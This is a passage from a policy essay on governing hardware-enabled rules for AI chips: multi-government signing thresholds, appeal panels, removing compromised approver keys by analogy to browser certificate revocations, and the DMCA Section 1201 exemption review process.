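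Approvers who refuse to sign are the most serious obstacle. Three of the seven governments can block a repeal. A court might order its own government to sign, but it has no power over the other six. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers accepting that any one approver could halt AI research by refusing to renew a ruleset, provided that chips running finished models could fall back on a baseline. The hospital's cluster would stop because it trains a model.

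A treaty could give an appeal panel its own key, which chips would accept only to suspend a rule for up to 90 days. The governments would then have to agree on a replacement or explain why they wanted the rule back. A thief with the panel's key could suspend useful rules too, so each suspension should require signatures from at least two panel members, each with a separate key.

### Removing an approver's key

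Suppose a thief steals government D's key, or D sells its signature. If changing the list of approvers takes six signatures, the other governments could remove D as follows:

1. They publish the evidence, and D has a short time to answer it.
2. All six sign an update that deletes D's public key and either adds a new one or adjusts the thresholds.
3. They sign the current ruleset again if D's signature was one of the five that approved it. Otherwise a chip that installed the new list before the ruleset would count only four valid signatures and reject the ruleset.
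4. Auditors use attestation to count the chips that still accept D's old key.

A chip will accept D's old key until it installs the new list. The thief can't change the rules with that key alone, but could supply the fifth signature if four corrupt governments supplied the other four. An offline chip would accept that update if it arrived before the new list, because the chip can't check whether D has lost its authority.

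Web browsers already remove signers in a similar way. Each browser keeps a list of trusted certificate authorities, which are companies such as DigiNotar that vouch for websites. In May 2024 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publicly asked the authority Entrust to explain repeated breaches of industry rules, including delays in cancelling faulty certificates. Entrust replied in June, and on 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Chrome's cut-off was 11 November 2024, after a small change to the schedule, and Mozilla's was 30 November.

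Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. Chrome applied the cut-off using dates signed by public certificate logs, so Entrust could not avoid it by backdating new certificates. Chips could similarly use a public log of updates to keep accepting D's signatures from before the theft and reject later ones. The other governments would then not have to sign the ruleset again.

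Browser makers can also act much faster. They withdrew their trust in DigiNotar within days of the news in late August 2011 that it had been broken into, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates on its own websites and had to replace them in a hurry. The Entrust schedule is a better model for removing an approver that has been careless, while the faster DigiNotar response is better for revoking a key that an attacker is using.

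Browser makers have an easier task than chip approvers would. Each decides alone and can update most of its users' browsers automatically. Neither Google nor Mozilla needed a court's permission to act against Entrust. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it was judging a competitor. Mozilla's public discussion let outsiders see the evidence, but Entrust had no independent body to appeal to.

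### The three-yearly review of digital locks

Copyright law provides a precedent for reviewing exceptions. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, bans people from breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a hospital scanner. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the dates of the current round:

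- 9 June 2026: the Office invites petitions.
- 24 August: petitions to renew old exemptions or create new ones are due.
- 28 September: comments on the renewal petitions are due.
- 28 October: after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the Office says that the Register will recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions.
- 7 December to 22 March 2027: supporters, opponents and then supporters again submit evidence on ten groups of proposals.
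- October 2027: renewed exemptions begin another three years.

An exemption is fairly easy to renew if nobody raises what the Office calls "meaningful opposition". The one exemption that met such opposition lets people break locks on medical devices to repair them. According to DOTmed, a trade publication, it dates from 2021 and covers material such as error logs and configuration files. Kerwin (2024) reports in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption* that the US medical regulator supported it for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, but not for modifying devices.

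Manufacturers challenged the DMCA exemption for medical device repair in court. On 7 June 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that they could do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to WilmerHale's *Copyright Development* (2024). Most export-control decisions cannot be challenged this way. The same court found the exemption reasonable and upheld it on 1 September 2026, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). Eight weeks later, the Copyright Office decided to treat the exemption's renewal as a new petition, so the repairers have to submit fresh evidence.

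In the previous round, the Register recommended more than two dozen exemptions and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). One exemption, for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, was refused even though NTIA, a telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, had supported it. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their own platforms rather than the ban on breaking locks. The earliest the researchers could obtain an exemption in the next round is October 2027, three years after the refusal.

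Supporters of a new exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses, under the Library of Congress's final rule (2024). Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object that people must repeatedly ask permission to do things that copyright law otherwise allows. The Copyright Office has simplified renewals, but its general counsel said that "we do invite Congress to consider permanent exemptions", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

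The rule-maker should have to show that a rule still works, and operators should have to prove only the facts of their own cases. Asking applicants for evidence makes some sense for repairers, who know better than officials which locks get in their way. The argument is weaker for chips, because the licensing office would hold the records of every failed check, while the hospital would have only its own.

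The Register's independence is also in dispute. The Trump administration tried to remove the Register, Shira Perlmutter, after her office released a draft report on AI training in May 2025. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that keeps her in her post, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026). The same month, the House passed a bill to make the Register a presidential appointee and end the Library's supervision of the Office. Joe Mullin argues on Techdirt's *copyright office* page that the bill would make the Office more political, and that the Office hasn't been neutral in the past.

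A successful petition can leave a repairer with permission to break a lock but no lawful supplier of the tool. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that separate provisions cover trafficking in such tools. An exemption that existed only in law would be even less use to the Penang hospital, because the enclosure is designed to destroy the chip's keys if anyone tries to break in. A chip authority that grants an exemption must therefore also sign it, so that the chip will accept it.

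### A review procedure with separate bodies

A procedure for chip rules could combine the hospital's appeal with a regular review of the rule. No body should appoint, pay or supervise the one that takes the next step:

| Step | Who takes it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn the operator and explain the failed check | The licensing office | Untested for chips that lock |
| 2. Decide within 48 hours whether the chips may run during the appeal | A duty adjudicator | Courts grant interim relief, but nobody has tested it on chips |
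| 3. Inspect the site | An accredited inspector | US export officials already visit foreign buyers |
| 4. Decide the case and award compensation | An appeal panel | Courts and tribunals do this for other official errors |
| 5. Review the rule every two years, or sooner after repeated errors | A public review office | The copyright review, though its applicants have the burden of proof |
| 6. Sign a suspension, a repeal or a new list of approvers | The seven governments | Browser makers remove signers, but joint signing by rival governments is untested |
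| 7. Count the chips that still apply the old rule and publish the result | Independent auditors | ICANN measured adoption of the new internet root key, but nobody has done this for a rule on AI chips |

The licensing office would have 24 hours to sign any exception that the adjudicator or the panel ordered. If the governments ignored a finding that a rule was unlawful, the appeal panel could use its suspension key, which is also untested.

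Before the governments apply a location rule to anyone else, they could try the untested steps on their own chips, so that a hospital isn't the first to find out whether those steps work. They could deliberately lock a few dozen chips, including some that are offline, and measure how long it takes to get them all running again.
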